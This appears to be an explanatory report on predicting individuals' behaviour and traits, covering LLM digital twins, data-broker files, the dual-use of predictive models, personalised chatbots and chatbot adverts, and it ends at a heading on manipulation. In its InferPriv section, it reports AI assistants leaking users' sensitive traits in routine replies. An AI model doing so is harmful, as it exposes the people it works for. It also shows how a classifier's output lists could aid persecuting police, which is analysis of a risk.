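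These results come from 2,121 families, with outcomes predicted six years ahead. Public agencies that score people for risk often look only weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier. But unlike Cantrell and colleagues, agencies have to apply a model to later years than those it was trained on, which makes prediction harder.

### Language models as digital twins

Some researchers now try to predict individuals without training a separate model for each outcome. They give an LLM a long record of one real person's answers and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. The start-up Simile raised $100 million in February 2026 to develop such simulations.

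For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues surveyed 2,058 Americans on subjects including personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. They gave most of each person's answers to GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were 72% accurate on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the model predicts 6, for example, the prediction scores 83%. Because of this partial credit, random answers scored 59%. When participants answered the same questions again a few weeks later, their new answers matched their earlier ones with 82% accuracy. The model's score was therefore a little over halfway between the score for random answers and the participants' own.

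This doesn't show how much the personal data contributed, because an LLM can already predict fairly well how people in general answer surveys. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured that contribution by running 19 new studies with participants from the same group. They gave the model different amounts of information about each person and compared its answers with the person's own on 164 outcomes.

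| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Within the margin of error, the twins were no more accurate with the full record than with 14 demographic facts. The full record did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins put people in the right order. Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. If two people answer 2 and 4, a model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are each wrong by one point per person, but only the second shows who scored higher. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

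Twins can also reproduce the average result of an experiment while predicting almost nothing about individuals. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12 experimental comparisons from Toubia and colleagues' data. In one, some participants read about a choice in terms of gains and others in terms of losses. The loss wording makes people more willing to take a risk. The wording shifted participants' answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins got the average effect roughly right. But among people who read the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 comparisons was 0.028. Response prediction is harder still, because it requires predicting the difference between the same person's answers under two conditions.

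*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports much better results for 500 members of a large German household panel, with a best accuracy of 79% and a best correlation of 0.59. In one model, the personal data raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the study by Peng and colleagues. The main reason for caution is that Kinzinger and Hartmann picked their test questions at random from the same survey as the twins' background data. A twin might therefore infer one answer about a person's job from several others about the same job, which is closer to filling in missing survey answers than to predicting what someone will do.

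### Clicks and purchases

Individual clicks can be hard to predict, even though a platform learns within seconds whether a visitor clicked and can use the result to improve its next prediction. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions by 3,526 customers who had agreed to share their data. The researchers gave each model the current page and everything the customer had done so far in the session, then asked it to predict the next action. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the models without special training, was right 11.9% of the time. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on other sessions was right 17.3% of the time.

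The test is strict because a page can offer dozens of things to click and only one counts as correct. But the models were also poor at predicting whether a session would end in a purchase. The smaller model's F1 was 0.34 and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.20. About 14% of all sessions ended in a purchase, so if the test sessions were similar, predicting a purchase every time would have scored about 0.24. These models are old, and later ones may do better. *Customer-R1* (2025) notes that such simulators tend to learn what an average customer does next and miss differences between individuals.

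As with the pregnancy coupons, predictions can be profitable even if they are often wrong about individuals. *Denoised IPW-Lasso for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation in Randomized Experiments* (2025) gives an example of response prediction with data from the advertising company Criteo. People were chosen at random to see an advert, so the researchers could estimate its effect on visits to a website. They ranked a sample of 100,000 people by predicted response. Showing the advert only to the top half would have produced an estimated 236 extra visits, or 91% of the gain from showing it to everyone, compared with about 50% for a random half. The ranking clearly worked for the group, although nobody can check whether it was right about any one person.

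The gains from a single change are often tiny. *Optimal signals assignment for eBay View Item page* (2025) describes models that choose which prompts to display on a product's page. One of them increased the number of times buyers added an item to their cart by 0.36%. If 10% of visitors normally add an item, that would raise the share to 10.036%. An experiment would need about 11 million visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A very large marketplace can run experiments on this scale, keep the changes that work and test more, whereas someone predicting births has to wait years to find out whether the model was right.

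### Whether commercial data would do better

Companies hold kinds of data that these studies of life outcomes lacked. Phones and websites record behaviour continuously, whereas the American families answered questions only once every few years. Cantrell and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to such data or to shorter periods. Neither they nor Sivak and colleagues had people's search histories or card payments, so their findings don't rule out that companies with these records could make much better predictions.

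The Dutch contest suggests that the kind of data matters more than the amount. One question about intentions helped prediction more than decades of official records did. Some commercial data comes close to revealing those intentions. A woman who searches for fertility clinics reveals something that her tax return does not contain, and a model with access to her searches might well predict better than one using the Dutch registers, though only for people who leave comparable traces.

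Large amounts of ordinary online activity seem less useful. When Matz and colleagues predicted people's incomes, adding Facebook data to basic demographic details improved accuracy only modestly. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three other models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate. However, the study tested predictions of traits rather than behaviour, and the models were not recent.

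Kinzinger and Hartmann are more optimistic. They argue that the German panel resembles the records firms build up through loyalty schemes and repeat surveys, because nobody designed it for making digital twins and some of its questions are much more informative than others. Their twins improved as they received more answers, though most of the improvement came from the first three-quarters of the data. But panel members answer direct questions about their health, families and finances, while a loyalty scheme mostly records what people bought. Kinzinger and Hartmann did not test their method on purchase records.

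## What makes a predictive model dual-use

A technology is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The term comes from arms control, where it had a narrower meaning. Predictions can be wrong about many people and still be worth buying, and the buyer may have quite different aims from the person who made them.

### From weapons parts to research

In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) report that the earliest use of the term "dual-use" they could find is in a 1993 text about technologies that help make weapons of mass destruction but also have legitimate applications. In 2004 the US National Research Council described dual-use technologies as civilian technologies that also have military uses. European export law still defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex's official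 summary, *Dual use export controls*.

A second meaning of "dual use" came from biology. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on synthetic biology, describes how concern moved from technologies to research, because a scientific result can help people who want to do harm as well as those who want to do good. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, gives the example of a technique for spraying bacteria that kill gypsy moths. The same technique can spray anthrax, because the two bacteria are very similar.

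This second meaning suits predictive models better. A shop, a landlord and an insurer could use a pregnancy score in very different ways, but all of those uses are civilian. If dual use meant only civil and military use, the score would qualify only if it also had a military use.

People can use almost anything to do harm, so a definition based only on possible harm would cover almost everything. Forge therefore argues that an item is dual-use only if weapons are not its main purpose and there is either a sufficiently high risk that somebody will turn it into a weapon or a sufficiently great threat that somebody will use it in an improvised one. On this view, scissors are dual-use from airport security until the passenger leaves the baggage hall.

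Forge's definition covers only weapons, but the idea behind it also applies to personal data. A model that infers religion is clearly dual-use in a country whose police arrest members of a minority faith, but may not be in one where nobody would act on the inference. Records of behaviour can outlast a government, so a risk that is low when a company collects the data may be high ten years later.

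European rules on exporting surveillance technology instead classify an item by the purpose of its design. Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), an item counts as a cyber-surveillance item only if covert surveillance of people was the main purpose of its design. Products for purely commercial purposes such as marketing are excluded, even if someone could use them to watch people. Target's pregnancy model would therefore not count, even if a police force bought it.

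Calling something dual-use does not settle whether anyone should build or sell it. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue that the label only describes a technology, and that a moral judgement also has to consider who uses it, for what and with what effect on others. They ask whether opponents of military research would deny soldiers a better brain scanner. People may also disagree about which uses are good. Kosinski and colleagues suggest improving products and services by, for example, showing anxious people insurance adverts that emphasise security and showing calm people adverts that emphasise possible threats. They present this as more relevant marketing, but others might call it manipulation.

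### Secondary use, function creep and misuse

A model can be dual-use even if nobody has ever harmed anyone with it, because the term describes what people could do with it. Secondary use means actually using data or a model for a purpose other than the one it was made for, and is often harmless. If Target let medical researchers use its pregnancy scores to study who takes prenatal vitamins, that would be a secondary use and might well be a good one.

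*Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, a 2025 article, defines misuse as any unethical or malicious application. A Target employee who looked up a former girlfriend's score would be misusing it. Misuse can also be a model's first use, for example if a government builds a model to find members of a banned religion. Forge would not call such a model dual-use, because he reserves the term for things that also have a good or at least harmless purpose.

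Function creep is the gradual spread of a system to purposes beyond the one that justified it. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) noticed that scholars constantly used the phrase without defining it, and asked why they considered a gradual change bad. He answered by defining it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system is properly for. Each step looks like a continuation of what the system already does, but the system ends up doing something different in kind, and people miss the chance to debate the change because they don't notice it.

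Suppose Target first uses its pregnancy score to time coupons, then to decide how many nappies each branch should stock, then to forecast which branches will need temporary staff because employees there are expecting, and finally to decide which employees to promote. A marketing tool has become a personnel tool without any change to the score. If Target instead announced that it was selling the scores to an insurer, this would be a secondary use but hardly function creep, because everyone could see it happen.

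Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, argues that function creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate, and that scholars wrongly treat it as an exception. Developers build face recognition, for example, to be repurposed. Kornweitz also describes a case in which people felt endangered although the system had not changed. The UN World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company with ties to the intelligence services. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to the Americans. The World Food Programme said that Palantir had no access to the personal data, but that did not remove the danger.

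This is a good reason not to judge a system only by what it currently does. It is a weaker objection to Koops, whose definition does not require function creep to be rare, and a routine change can still need debate. Kornweitz's own examples include a beneficial change of purpose. Researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer used the scores from a system that rated patients' health risks to show that it underrated black patients, because it treated past spending on care as a measure of need.

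### Data, model and score

Target could give another organisation its shopping records, the formula it trained on them or the list of scores. Any of these can be dual-use, but they differ in how many purposes they can serve and how much skill it takes to use them.

The data can serve more purposes than anything else that goes into a predictive model. In the Facebook Likes study, the researchers compressed the table of Likes before they used any information about traits, so to predict another trait they needed only to fit a regression on some people whose trait they knew. Anyone who keeps such a table can therefore decide years later what to infer from it.

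A conventional trained model estimates only the trait it was trained for, but its owner can share the weights without sharing the records behind them, and the recipient can apply the model to people who were never in those records. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) warn that models trained on patients' data for clinical research could end up being used to score insurance risks or screen job applicants. On their project's website, they imagine psychiatric patients who volunteer recordings of their speech so that researchers can train a model to detect depression. Many would agree because it could improve diagnosis. An employer could then run the model on recorded job interviews.

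A company already offers employers software for recognising depressed applicants by their voices, according to heise online's *AI models*, an article about the pair's research. In the imagined case, the patients consented, but the harm falls on applicants who contributed no data and were never asked. The model may also be less accurate for them, since people in a job interview speak differently from people talking to a psychiatrist.

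LLMs are an exception, because a single model can estimate many traits that its developers never chose as targets. The user only has to give it some of a person's writing and ask about a trait.

A score predicts one thing about one person, so it can serve fewer purposes than the data or the model. But it is the easiest of the three to act on, because using a list of names and scores takes no statistical skill. The list may also come without any explanation of how often the scores are wrong. A landlord who sees "pregnant: 38" next to an applicant's name may not realise that she is probably not pregnant.

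These differences also affect what someone can take back. Forge points out that one failure to control the supply of an object need not be permanent, but knowledge of how to make a weapon cannot be taken back once it is released. The same is true of the method in the Likes study, because anyone can read the paper and repeat the procedure on other data. Deleting the Likes would not erase a model already trained on them, and deleting the model would not recall a list its owner had already sold.

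### One model and three lists

The figures from the Likes study show that the value of a score depends on who holds it. The model had an AUC of 0.88 for telling gay men from straight men, and 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. At that rate, 430 out of 10,000 men would be gay and 9,570 straight.

The calculation again assumes that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. Let d be the distance between the averages of the two groups, and t the distance of the threshold above the straight men's average, both in standard deviations. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than x standard deviations above its average. Then:

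d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.88) ≈ 1.66

recall = 1 − Φ(t − d)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

To flag half of the gay men, the threshold t has to equal their average score, 1.66. About 4.8% of the straight men also score above it. The other rows in the table come from the same formulas.

| Share of gay men caught | Gay men flagged | Straight men flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 43 | 15 | 74% |
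| Half | 215 | 460 | 32% |
| Nine in ten | 387 | 3,370 | 10% |

The first row is the least certain because it depends on how many straight men score almost three standard deviations above their average, and real scores often have more extreme values than a bell curve. If 0.5% of straight men scored that high instead of 0.16%, the list would include 48 of them and its precision would drop to 47%.

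**An event recommender** is an app that suggests things to do. Suppose one is used to tell gay men about a film festival. The middle list works well for this, because a man on it is about seven times as likely to be gay as a man picked at random. The straight men on the list see a suggestion that doesn't interest them, and the gay men it misses may not hear about the festival, but both mistakes are usually minor. The more serious risk is that someone else sees the suggestion on a man's screen and concludes that he is gay, which can hurt him whether or not it is true.

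**A political campaign** wants votes. In an invented example, a message about gay rights wins two votes for every 100 gay men who receive it and loses one for every 100 straight men. Among ten million men, the short list would gain the campaign about 700 votes, while the middle list, which is a thousand times as long, would lose it about 300 overall. Many of the campaign's mistakes lose it votes, so it has a reason to set a high threshold. But the result depends on how people respond to the message, which the model does not estimate.

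In a country where homosexuality is a crime, a persecuting police force could use any of the lists. If it has few officers, it might start with the 58 men on the short list, nearly three-quarters of whom are gay. With more officers, it could question all 675 men on the middle list and search their phones. The police would lose little more than time, but 460 straight men would be questioned and searched because of the model's mistakes. Poor precision therefore doesn't protect anyone from a force that is willing to question people the model has misclassified.

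A more accurate model would mostly be an improvement for the recommender's users. If the police used it, it would misidentify fewer straight men as gay but expose more gay men, who suffer because the prediction is right. Kosinski and colleagues warn that such predictions, even when incorrect, could threaten a person's "well-being, freedom, or even life".

The police would also be looking mainly for men who hide their orientation, and nobody knows how accurate the model would be for them.

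### Whether the three uses need the same capability

Although one score served everybody in that example, personalisation, manipulation and surveillance have different requirements beyond the record of behaviour they all start from.

| | Personalisation | Manipulation | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of behaviour | Yes | Yes, to target individuals | Yes |
| Labelled trait, such as "gay" | No | No, but it can suggest what to try | Often |
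| Name, address or other means of finding the person | No | No, if the message can reach their screen | Yes |
| Response prediction | Sometimes | Yes, to choose what works on whom | No |
| Reliable detection of rare cases | No | No | Yes, unless false accusations cost the watcher little |

Personalisation can work without names or labelled traits. A recommender could find users with similar values on the components from the Likes study and suggest pages that those users liked. It might suggest the film festival to a man even though its database has no field for sexual orientation, and it could identify him by a random number stored on his phone. If the suggestion is wrong, he scrolls past it and the recommender shows him something else.

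To manipulate people individually, a company has to know what changes their behaviour. It may correctly infer that a customer is anxious but not know whether a warning about burglars would make her buy insurance or close the page. To find out, it has to run an experiment, which requires a way to reach people. The company does not need to know why a message works, or even that the people it works on are anxious.

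Personalisation and manipulation often involve the same kind of experiment. A music service can test which playlists keep people listening, just as a casino app can test which offers keep them betting. The methods may be identical, so the two practices differ in what the company tries to increase and how it gets people to act. They are therefore technically closer to each other than either is to surveillance.

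Surveillance requires identification, because police cannot question someone they know only as a random number on a phone until somebody connects that number to a name or a place. Police looking for something rare also need a far more accurate model than a recommender does. Suppose that one man in 10,000 is planning an attack, and that a model detects such men as accurately as the model in the Likes study detected gay men. A threshold that gave a 50% chance of flagging the attacker would also flag about 480 innocent men. The same accuracy would be good enough for an advertiser, because the people flagged would still be about ten times as likely as average to have the trait.

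Personalisation, manipulation and surveillance therefore share the same raw material but differ in most of what else they need. How much protection this gives depends on how hard it is to get the missing labels, names or response predictions. Labels can be easy to get, since a few hundred people with a known trait may be enough to turn an unlabelled recommender into a tool for inferring that trait. Names are easy to get for a shop that takes card payments and harder for an app that never asks for them. Response prediction is the hardest to take from someone else, because it usually requires experiments on the people concerned. A police force that seized a retailer's database would get the shopping records and the names, but it would learn little about how to change anyone's mind unless the retailer had run such experiments and kept the results.

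### The Acxiom files

Data brokers sell identification, labelled traits and predictions together, which removes some of those obstacles. In 2026 the American organisation Consumer Reports encouraged people to request their files from Acxiom, a large broker, and other companies. The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) reports on the more than 100 files that had come back. Across the files that reporters reviewed, Acxiom had made predictions in over 3,000 categories.

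Many of Acxiom's predictions are ordinary marketing ones. It scored people from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to spend money at Nike or Buffalo Wild Wings, and estimated whether they were in the market for a Tesla Cybertruck. Other categories are much more sensitive, including alcohol use, body mass index, whether people had enough to eat, whether they could pay medical bills and how likely they were to have a mammogram. Acxiom states that its marketing products may also include race, ethnicity and religious affiliation where the law permits.

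The files also contain identifying details. A recommender can work without these, but with them, a state that bought a file would know whose it was. The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026), a companion article, lists names, addresses and Social Security numbers, and reports that brokers can also hold identifiers for a person's phone, television and car. The file on Tracey Reed, who works for a non-profit organisation in Oregon, ran to 58 pages and gave the latitude and longitude of places where Acxiom believed she had lived.

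Response prediction is harder to find. One of the scores estimates how likely a person is to respond to an offer to consolidate a student loan. This may not be response prediction, because the people who score high may be those who would have consolidated their loans anyway.

Much of the information is wrong. Reed said so of her own file, and another report contained six different guesses at one person's age. The Markup's articles do not give an overall error rate, and people who volunteer for such a project may not be typical. The reporters also focused on Acxiom partly because it had answered in detail. According to Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data*, a third of data brokers did not fulfil the requests they received.

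The privacy experts The Markup interviewed thought the list of buyers was the most revealing part of the files. Laws in Oregon and Minnesota now require companies to disclose who bought a person's data, and the files named more than 100 companies, including General Motors, the banks Citi and JPMorgan Chase, the insurers GEICO and State Farm, and Janssen Pharmaceuticals.

A company's name on that list does not show what it did with the data. An insurer might use estimates of people's weight to decide who receives an advert for a gym discount, and a mistake would waste a little money. If it used the same estimates to set prices, a person whose estimate was wrong could pay more for years without knowing why. Consumer Reports told The Markup that its own membership department uses information from brokers, including Acxiom, to estimate who is likely to join, but not to set prices.

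## Personalisation: what inference adds for the user

Personalisation, or adapting a service to its user, is a common justification for keeping profiles because the people profiled should get a better service in return. The size of the improvement depends partly on the method, and measured gains are sometimes small.

### How a service adapts to one person

A film or shopping site that recommends what similar users liked, which it can do without labelling anyone's traits, is using a method called collaborative filtering. A program can measure how similar two users are with a simple formula:

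similarity = shared Likes ÷ √(first person's Likes × second person's Likes)

Suppose Ana and Ben have each liked four films, three of them the same, while Cara has liked nine, only one of which Ana also liked. Ana's similarity is 3 ÷ √(4 × 4) = 0.75 with Ben and 1 ÷ √(4 × 9) = 0.17 with Cara, so the site recommends Ben's remaining film ahead of Cara's other eight. The method doesn't work for a new user who hasn't liked anything, because there are no likes to compare with other users'.

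Other services look up statements in the user's profile, such as "vegetarian" or "has two children", when they rank products or write a reply. *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Meta planned to personalise its chatbot's replies with data on what people do on other companies' websites and apps. Meta already used this data to choose adverts. Users can turn the personalisation off, but Meta will still collect the data.

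AI assistants can also carry information from one conversation into the next. Usually, a program summarises earlier chats and adds the summary to the text the model receives with the user's next question. This leaves the model itself unchanged.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memories, which record what a user has told the assistant, from inferences, which go beyond it. If Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, the assistant might store her request as a memory and infer that she feels under pressure at work. The distinction gives Alice limited protection, because a model that receives the memory can draw the inference at any time.

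### How much users gain

The Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) lists several hoped-for benefits of personalised language models, including better teaching, technology that more people can use and answers that respect differing values. It gives no figures for how large these benefits are.

The earlier experiments they describe had mixed results. In one, researchers trained models further on data about users' preferences. Users preferred these models' replies to unpersonalised ones and to replies from models that only received information about the user in the prompt. In another, giving a chatbot access to earlier conversations did not make it more engaging or likeable. It also had no effect on users' social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool.

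One reason for small gains may be that a request already contains most of the relevant information. If someone asks for a vegetarian recipe, knowing her age or job would hardly improve the answer. Personal data should help more when the user leaves something out, or when an assistant has to act without asking her first.

### The Google DeepMind trial

Akbulut and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which people discussed relationship topics, such as setting boundaries and showing appreciation, with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. All participants first completed a long questionnaire about their personality, life events and hobbies. The chatbot received a summary of each person's answers in the survey group, summaries of the person's earlier sessions in the memory group, and neither in the control group. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished.

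In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, rated it as more competent and useful, and reported more intimate conversations. These ratings rose about as fast without personalisation as with it, even though people noticed the tailoring. Both personalised groups rated their chatbot as more personalised than the control group did (by 0.67 standard deviations for the memory group and 0.79 for the survey group).

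Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure explains most of the changes. This is plausible, but participants also discussed a new topic each day, and the study had no group without a chatbot. Some of the change may therefore come from the topics or from participants getting used to the study.

The groups differed mainly in how they responded to advice and how much they disclosed. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot they have just met appears to know them. That cannot explain the result in the memory group, whose chatbot had no memories on the first day. They acknowledge in a footnote that the cause may instead be the personalisation instructions,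 which only these two groups' chatbots received. By the last day, the gap had narrowed considerably.

After five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than at the start, while people in the survey group were not. A chatbot that draws on a questionnaire may seem more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend, but the trial did not test this. The evidence for the difference is weak, because of all the planned comparisons between a personalised group and the control group, only the one on comfort asking experts remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and it came from an analysis that departed from the original plan.

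Memory may also encourage people to reveal more. The number of personal disclosures in participants' messages grew faster in the memory group and averaged 3.34, compared with 3.04 in the control group. The difference in averages was just short of statistical significance. People in the memory group did not report disclosing more, so if the effect is real, they were probably unaware of it. It would also reinforce itself, since each disclosure adds to what the chatbot can draw on the next day.

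The trial's chatbots had instructions to use what participants had stated and not to speculate further, so the trial does not show how people react when an assistant relies on traits they never mentioned.

### Which inferences users accept

Monteiro and colleagues studied that question with 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. They built a tool that extracts facts from a person's exported chat history and uses a language model to make inferences from them about the person's identity, psychology, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Each inference links to the messages it is based on. Participants explored the results and then rated about 12 inferences each, for a total of 215 ratings. They chose half of these inferences themselves, and the tool selected the other half for being especially sensitive.

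Participants judged 77% of the inferences to be accurate. Unlike the labellers in the Reddit studies, they knew the truth about the person described. However, vague statements about character are easy to agree with. Participants reacted with more curiosity than distress. The average comfort rating was 4.0 out of 5, and one participant compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

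People's comfort with an inference depended heavily on whether it surprised them. The average comfort rating was 4.82 for inferences that people found neither intrusive nor surprising, 3.17 for those they found intrusive but expected, and 1.74 for those they found both intrusive and surprising. One woman did not dispute the inference that she might be socially isolated, but she was startled that anyone could work it out from her chats.

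Some of the inferences people rejected were wrong. One man had pasted a job advert into ChatGPT, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about him. It also treated another participant's single request as a habit. Other inferences were correct but unwelcome. Participants thought 23 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate were not worth the system having. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no reason for it to store anything about family, and another objected to an inference that revealed unpublished research.

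Participants also cared about who would use an inference and why. Their average comfort was 3.75 with the AI company using it to improve later conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it to choose adverts and 2.34 with outside tools using it to act on their behalf. They were most protective of inferences about relationships and least protective of those about interests.

The users wanted more specific controls than a single switch for personalisation. They wanted to correct false inferences, keep some true ones from being passed on and have others expire when the task was over. Several wanted to approve any sharing with outsiders. Monteiro and colleagues propose letting users accept or reject each new inference after seeing the messages it came from, but acknowledge that constant requests for permission could become a burden.

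The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI, so the averages may not hold for other users. The inferences also came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT may not draw or keep the same ones.

### Private traits in innocuous messages

The preference for keeping inferences within the platform is hard to satisfy once an assistant writes to other people for its user. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user with diabetes whose assistant answers a message from a travel coordinator at work. The assistant asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies without mentioning diabetes, but the coordinator can easily guess. In the Reddit studies, people left such clues in their own writing, whereas here the assistant adds them to a message the user may not have read.

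To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues created ten fictional users, each with 27 everyday memories. They added records that pointed to one of ten sensitive traits, such as pregnancy, gout, Judaism or financial distress, and had five recent models answer ten routine messages about hotels, transport, meals and meetings. Another language model then read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the sender's private traits.

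The researchers considered only tasks that an assistant could complete without using the sensitive records. For each combination of user, trait and task, they generated five replies and counted a leak if any of them allowed a correct guess. Since the guesser might be right by luck, they repeated the test without the sensitive records and subtracted the result:

leakage = share guessed with the records − share guessed without them

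| Model | Trait named, ordinary instructions | Trait guessed, ordinary instructions | Trait named, privacy instruction | Trait guessed, privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
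| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The privacy instruction told the models not to overshare sensitive information and to include only what the recipient needed. With it, most models almost never named the trait, but the guesser could still often infer it. More reasoning did not solve the problem either. With the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol's leakage on a single guess was 24.8% at the lowest reasoning setting and 23.9% at the highest. Removing the trait's name from the stored records made almost no difference, because a list of insulin and glucose monitors is as informative as the word "diabetes".

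These figures are closer to a worst case than to everyday experience. A user sends one reply rather than five, so the risk from a single message is lower, possibly about a fifth as high. The guesser also had instructions to look for private traits, which a hotel clerk normally has no reason to do. But a colleague who receives many messages may notice a pattern without looking for one.

The same experiment shows why people might want such an assistant. With the privacy instruction, the models met all the user's necessary requirements, such as a vegetarian meal or a free time slot, in 90% to 96% of cases, at most 2.3 percentage points lower than without it. Huang and colleagues also argue that an assistant can often be both helpful and discreet, for instance by asking whether the room has a fridge without explaining why. They suggest withholding memories that a task does not need, having another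 model rewrite the reply, and asking the user before sending anything that might give a trait away.

### Adverts based on conversations

An assistant's maker can also use conversations for its own business. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By the end of August they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, reports a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

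Other companies have made different choices. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) compared their policies in early December 2026, mainly using the companies' own help and privacy pages.

| Service | Adverts in the chat | What can influence the adverts | Can the user turn personalisation off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on the Free and Go plans | Current chat and rough location; with personalisation, also past chats, memories and clicks on adverts | Yes |
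| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | Current chat; with personalisation, also past chats, memories and other Microsoft data | Yes |
| Google AI Mode | Yes, in some countries | The search; with personalisation, also Google's advertising profile | Yes |
| Meta AI | No, but chats influence adverts on Facebook and Instagram outside the EU, the UK and South Korea | Typed and spoken chats, except on topics Meta lists as sensitive | No |
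| Gemini app, Claude, Perplexity | No | n/a | n/a |

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system chooses adverts by their expected relevance and results, using the context and intent of the conversation. Adverts appear below the answer with a label, and OpenAI states that they do not influence the answer. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but not chats, memories or names.

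This arrangement falls between two cases in the study by Monteiro and colleagues. Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using inferences to improve conversations, and much less comfortable with advertisers using them to choose adverts. In ChatGPT, the company keeps the information but uses it on behalf of advertisers. The study paired each recipient with only one purpose, so it cannot show whether the recipient or the purpose bothered people.

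OpenAI also relies on inference to protect users. It does not show adverts to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, and it estimates age partly from when people use ChatGPT and what they discuss. It also keeps adverts away from conversations about health or politics, which requires its software to recognise those subjects. That rule limits where adverts appear, but the help page does not explain whether an old chat about an illness could influence which hotel advert a person sees later.

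Information also reaches the system from outside the chat. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) summarises tests in which the news site 404 Media found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers and show adverts to the matching users. OpenAI replied that this requires at least 25,000 matches and that advertisers cannot see who matched. Advertisers can also install OpenAI's tracking code on their own websites. When Zoltan's publication tested American telehealth sites, the code sent OpenAI the full web address of a page about erectile dysfunction.

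Chatbot sites can also leak data to third parties. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports a study by the Spanish research institute IMDEA in which rejecting cookies left about 81% of the third-party services on chatbot sites active. A chat's title often summarises its subject, so it can be revealing even if the conversation stays private.

OpenAI's main argument for adverts is that they pay for free access. Free users can refuse adverts, but then get fewer messages and may lose features such as image generation. Free access benefits users, but it does not depend on personalisation, since a person who turns personalisation off still sees adverts and keeps the full free service. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI launched adverts without personalisation, choosing them based on the current chat, language and general location. Using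 past chats may make adverts more relevant, but OpenAI's help page gives no figure for how much users gain.

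## Manipulation: what it is and whether personal data makes it stronger

OpenAI chooses the adverts in ChatGPT partly by their expected results. An advert may get results by showing a person something she has good reason to want, or by reaching her when she is too tired or lonely to think about the price. Most people would call only the second case manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes it manipulation, and experiments have produced conflicting evidence on how much personal data adds to a message's effect.

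### Three definitions

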